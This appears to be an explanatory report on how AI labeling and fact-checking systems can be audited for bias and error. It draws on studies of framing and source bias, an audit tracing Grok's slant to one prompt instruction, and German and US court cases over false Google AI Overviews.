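If the developer doubles the weight on approval, the labeler chooses the vaguer and less accurate draft. Readers could not tell from the finished label that the developer had done this.

These goals can conflict in other ways too. Equalising the number of flags on each party's posts makes the labels less accurate if one party posts more falsehoods. A reward for changing readers' minds would discourage honest hedging, since hedged corrections are less persuasive. Adjusting a labeler until it uses "bullish" and "bearish" equally often can worsen its calibration if its original lean matched the market.

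One way to limit the damage is to make accuracy a requirement instead of one reward among several. If only drafts that are at least 85% likely to be accurate are considered for approval, "disputed" is excluded, and raters' preferences affect only how the labeler words a well-supported verdict. The developer still has to choose the minimum. At 95%, neither draft would qualify, and the Tarnwick post would get no label.

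## How can a labeling system be audited and made to correct its errors?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a labeler's priorities by testing it. A common audit compares its labels with expert ratings, which works only for posts that experts have judged. In a matched-pair test, which needs no experts, the auditor changes one feature of a post that shouldn't affect the label, such as the author's name, and checks whether the label changes.

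### Changing one feature at a time

The stated source of a text is an obvious feature to change in an audit. Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), as cited in Lai's *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), reports that models' judgements shifted systematically when the stated source changed.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, changed the headline instead. For each of 30 real and 30 invented events, they wrote five Chinese headlines: one objective, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales. The table shows how severity ratings changed compared with the objective headline,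 and how much of this bias disappeared when the models could also read the article.

| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Bias removed by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The event was the same in every version, so its severity rating should have been too. The misleadingness ratings are harder to interpret. Negative verbs raised them by 0.33 to 1.06 points, but a loaded headline may actually be more misleading, and the verbs also raised the ratings given by 20 people by 0.76 points.

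The emotional headlines also used approximate numbers, which give readers slightly different information, so the emotional wording may not explain the whole effect. Still, giving a labeler the full article is an easy improvement, and an operator whose labeler reads only headlines should disclose that.

Some features, such as a story's topic, can't be swapped without changing the facts. Lai therefore compared groups of real articles, 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories. Models judged the text alone, without searching the web.

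DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labeled 17.5% of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no significant gap between the two categories.

A gap between groups can have many causes, so Lai used matched pairs to test one of them, writing style. DeepSeek's model rewrote 50 entertainment stories in the style of hard news. If style had caused the false flags, most of them should have disappeared. DeepSeek-V3.2 falsely flagged five stories both before and after the rewrite, because it corrected three mistakes but made three new ones. GPT-5.2 corrected two mistakes and made seven new ones, going from 11 false flags to 16, but this increase could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18).

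The models' stated reasons suggest other causes. Of the 85 false flags that Lai examined, about a third were explained by the claim that reports about private life are impossible to verify, and a quarter by a general distrust of entertainment journalism. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an entertainment-news fact-checker removed 77 of 155 false flags, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fake stories. The same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2, so an operator who changes models has to test the fix again.

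### How many posts does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor suspects that a labeler flags 20% of one party's posts and 25% of the other's. A small sample could miss this gap or show one that doesn't exist. Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of posts they need from each side is approximately

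n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve for 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090 posts per side. Detecting a gap between 20% and 21% would take about 25,600 posts per side.

An audit of false flags needs even more posts, because only true posts can be falsely flagged. If half of each side's posts are true, the auditor has to fact-check about 2,180 posts per side to find 1,090 true ones.

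A matched-pair test can be much smaller because each post is compared with itself. Suppose changing the author's party adds a flag to 6% of posts and removes one from 1%. That is also a gap of five points, but about 220 posts, each labeled twice, would be enough to detect it. More posts are needed if the labels also vary at random. If the change adds a flag to 15% of posts and removes one from 10%, the gap is the same but the auditor needs about 780.

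### Tracing a slant to one instruction

Matched pairs can show that a label is slanted, but finding the cause usually requires access to the labeler's instructions. Outsiders had that rare access with X's "Explain this post". Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from a 2016 dataset, all still online and each from a different account. They sent the posts to Grok 4.1 Fast through its API, using X's published prompt and turning on web and X search.

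Grok explains each post in three bullet points. The researchers repeated every request five times, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it.

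The researchers measured slant in two ways. Support bias, or how much more often Grok backed pro-life posts than pro-choice ones, was an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval, 9 to 38). Opposition bias, or how much more often Grok contradicted pro-choice posts than pro-life ones, was an estimated 4 points (1 to 8). The intervals are wide because 15 claims about the same post provide much less information than claims about 15 different posts.

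This comparison alone doesn't prove that Grok was unfair, because the pro-life posts might have contained more claims that the evidence supported. The next step avoids that problem by using the same posts throughout. X's prompt has four guidelines for a good explanation, and the researchers removed each in turn.

The guideline to include only context and backstory made the claims more neutral, while the one about scientific studies made them less neutral. Neither guideline clearly favoured one side. The third guideline begins, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is slang for being unapologetic about one's views.) Including this guideline raised support bias by 20 points (11 to 28) and opposition bias by 5 (2 to 8). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

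Those words don't mention abortion, so a person who only read the prompt could not have confidently predicted the effect. Publishing a prompt is most useful when outsiders can also run it.

The audit covered one topic, used old posts, and relied on another language model as the judge. The researchers tested the published design through the API, not the explanations people saw on X. An auditor could check whether the two match by collecting live explanations of the same posts.

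### How a small slant could grow

People who read a slanted explanation may go on to write slanted posts, which influence others. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and what their contacts appear to think, with weight 1 − λ. The AI changes how a contact's opinion x appears to others:

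apparent opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The AI pulls every opinion toward ν, the position it treats as neutral, and the pull is stronger when m is smaller. If everyone has the same λ and the network is balanced, so that each person has as much total influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually moves by

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

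The one-off shift is the average change that the AI makes to people's original opinions. If the average opinion is 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and m is 0.9, the one-off shift is (1 − 0.9) × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.02. If λ, which measures how stubborn people are, is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9, and the long-run shift is 0.057. The slant grows because people absorb it and write from their new opinions, which the AI then slants too. If λ is 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift.

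In a more realistic test, the researchers measured how models changed posts when asked to improve them without altering the meaning. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. Models' stated opinions only roughly predicted their edits (a correlation of 0.41). They expressed positive opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it. An auditor therefore has to test the product itself, because a political questionnaire could give the wrong answer.

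The researchers then simulated opinions on abortion in a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom used Gemma to edit their posts. Across the settings they tried, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. That maximum comes from Gemma editing posts, not Grok explaining them. The simulated users also averaged each other's opinions for 100 rounds without any outside news. The simulation gives good reason to think small slants can add up, but it can't be used to estimate how much Grok's explanations have changed anyone's views.

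### What an auditor needs to see

| Material | What an auditor can do with it | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of labels, with times | Count errors and see what readers saw | Community Notes publishes notes and ratings |
| Prompts and display rules | Look for the cause of a slant | X publishes the "Explain this post" prompt and the Community Writer's code |
| Version history | Match each error to the version that made it | The public repository with X's prompts records changes to them |
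| Unlabeled items | Count missed falsehoods and check how the labeler selects posts | X has published how many posts the Community Writer drops at each stage |

X is unusually open by these standards, though its totals for dropped posts are less useful than the posts themselves would be. Robinhood's methodology page lists the kinds of information that go into its digests, but an auditor would learn much more from the prompt. Anyone can collect Google's AI Overviews by searching, but only Google can know which versions it showed to other people.

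European law could force companies to disclose some of this material. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data on "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slanted but accurate text would count as such a risk, or that the EU will enforce its rules firmly.

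### Why audits expire

An audit measures only how a labeler behaves at the time of the test. Deleting one sentence from X's prompt would have removed most of the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, and adding another sentence could create a new slant. Switching to a new model can change the results just as much.

Labels can also change when nobody has deliberately altered anything. Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly called fake, using the same prompt and with the randomness setting at zero, and it gave a different verdict on 94 of them. Because Lai reran only stories with a false flag, a changed verdict could only remove a flag. Some of the other stories would probably have gained one, so the overall error rate may have stayed about the same. A screenshot of one bad label is therefore weaker evidence about a labeler than an average over many posts.

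A practical way for an auditor to check a labeling system is to run it on the same set of posts after every update. The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same day, and the old version twice. If the old version's two runs differ on 8% of posts, and the old and new versions differ on 9%, the update probably changed little. If the old and new versions differ on 20%, the earlier audit no longer applies. Part of the set should stay secret, since a developer who knew the posts could train the model to pass.

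### Track records and tests of honesty

Regular testing could also give readers a public record to help them decide whom to trust. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes "reliability tracking" for public figures and organisations. Software would collect a person's past statements, sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have a language model score each one. A browser would then show the person's record and warn readers about unreliable speakers. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person.

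The proposal discusses several weaknesses. Many statements are too vague to score, so the software might average over several plausible readings. People could protect their scores by saying only safe things or deleting old mistakes, so the software would also have to track how interesting their claims are and what they delete. People with bad scores might sue or attack the system's credibility, and most readers might never use it.

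For disputed facts, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. This could defeat the purpose of the ratings, because supporters of different parties might see opposite ratings of the same politician. Ratings based on few claims are also imprecise. If 45 of a politician's 50 sampled claims are accurate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and the range for a single topic would be even wider.

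Reliability tracking may work better for labelers than for people, because a labeler produces thousands of verdicts in fixed categories, and outsiders can find its mistakes if the operator publishes the logs. A reliability rating for a public figure is itself a credibility score, so it would need its own audits.

Forethought also proposes "epistemic virtue evals", public tests of whether AI systems are calibrated, clear, unbiased and free of flattery and manipulation. One is a flip test, which changes only the organisation or ideology in a scenario. An auditor could give Google's AI a post accusing Google of hiding a product fault, then the same post about Tarnwick, and compare the verdicts. Another test would extract and check every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer, so that a model couldn't pass by using ambiguous wording.

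Developers may learn to pass such tests without becoming more honest, so Forethought recommends varying them. It expects most people won't look up the results, and hopes to reach journalists and developers instead. That seems realistic, since developers can train for a quality more easily once someone has measured it.

### The Munich ruling

An error can remain after someone finds it. In case 26 O 869/26, the regional court LG München I (2026) described how two Munich publishers tried to get Google to correct false AI Overviews about them.

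| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 20 | A search for the name of a publisher's online shop and "scam" produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices |
| January 26 | The same search produced a different Overview with further false claims |
| February 2 | The publishers' lawyers complained. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form |
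| February 10 | A search still produced a similar Overview |
| February 24 | Google asked for more information |
| May 28 | The court banned most of the claims, 115 days after the complaint |

The Overviews had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected the two, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word "scam".

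Under German law, an ordinary search engine is only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, and has to act once it is notified of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews. The court held Google directly liable instead, because Google chose to offer the system and controls its algorithms, and because an Overview answers in its own words and structure. The Overviews in this case also made claims that appeared in none of the sources.

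The court gave several reasons for not extending search engines' protection to AI Overviews. The internet would be unusable without search results, but people can manage without the Overviews. Google can compare an Overview with the pages it draws on, even if it can't investigate every website. And if Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims might have nobody to hold responsible, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

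Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could find out it is false. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The disputed texts no longer appeared by the time of the hearing, but the court still imposed the ban because Google had not signed a binding promise and couldn't rule out that its system would write the same claims again. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. Deleting a wrong label from a database usually removes it for good, but an operator whose model writes a new text for every search has to prevent a whole class of errors.

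A rule that every claim must appear in a linked page would have stopped the worst errors here, but it would also block many correct statements. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which the linked pages did not support 56% of correct answers.

The court did not decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. It also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, holding that neither Overview said this and that readers could at most have concluded it themselves. However, the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost those words. Under the principle the court applied, an unstated factual claim is unlawful only if the text forces the reader to infer it. A one-sided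 summary made up of true sentences would therefore be hard to challenge.

Liability may also suppress accurate warnings. Google had to provide evidence for the claims most damaging to the publishers' reputation, and complaints from unknown customers on review sites were not enough. Google might therefore have to remove an Overview's accurate warning that Tarnwick ignored its customers if customer reviews were the only evidence.

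Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its Overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify", the argument the court had just rejected. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on June 15 that the company considered the errors specific and narrow and planned to appeal. The ruling was not yet final, but because it was an interim injunction, the publishers could enforce it without waiting for an appeal.

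### Other courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided in Google's favor in case 52 O 62/26. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its products and linked to cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the judges held that Google doesn't present such texts as its own statements and has no "decisive influence" over their content.

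The two courts disagree about whose words an Overview contains, but both outcomes could be right. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the law firm SKW Schwarz points out that the AI text there mostly did not go beyond the ordinary search results below it. The Munich Overviews added false claims of their own.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* argues that German courts are converging on holding operators responsible for AI statements, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin decision doesn't fit that pattern. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question, though that case concerns unfair competition, not reputation.

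Pending cases in the United States are at an earlier stage. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No government had ever sued it. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a judge ruled only that Google had tried too late to move the case to federal court, according to Reason (2026).

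The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware because Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed on July 24, without deciding whether Google is liable.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams declined to dismiss the theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence. But a chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, because a chatbot can produce false statements about its design as easily as it can produce false accusations of crime. Matched-pair tests with other activists' names, or access to the prompts and training records, would be far more informative.

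The American plaintiffs face a harder task than the Munich publishers, who wanted the statements to stop and didn't have to prove that Google was at fault. In a US defamation case, a private plaintiff generally has to show at least carelessness, and a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. It isn't obvious how to apply that test when no person wrote or read the statement before it appeared.

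### How can a labeled author object?

Few people can afford a lawsuit over a "misleading" tag, and laws on AI and data offer little alternative. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act only lets victims complain to a regulator, and that the EU's data protection law covers individuals but not companies.

Authors therefore depend mostly on what the operator provides. Google has an online form, but three weeks after the Munich publishers used it, they had received only a request for more information. On Community Notes, an author has to hope that raters will turn against the note, and X won't display a note defending the post. Someone who disagrees with Grok's reply to a post can answer in the thread, but readers who have already left won't see the answer.

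A better process would send each objection, along with the evidence for the label, to a person who hadn't approved that label. The operator could mark the label "under review" in the meantime and, if it proved wrong, tell the people who had seen it. The operator should also find out why the error occurred and search for other errors with the same cause.

Removing labels whenever someone objects would be a mistake. The hypothetical labeler from earlier flagged 450 false posts and 100 true ones. Suppose authors object to 20% of the flags on false posts and 30% of the flags on true ones. The operator would receive 90 unjustified objections and 30 justified ones, so accepting them all would remove three correct flags for every wrong one.

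Even if reviewers decided every objection correctly, 70 wrong flags would remain because nobody complained about them. The operator would also learn nothing about the false posts it failed to flag, since their authors have no reason to report them. To find both kinds of error, it would still need to check posts at random.
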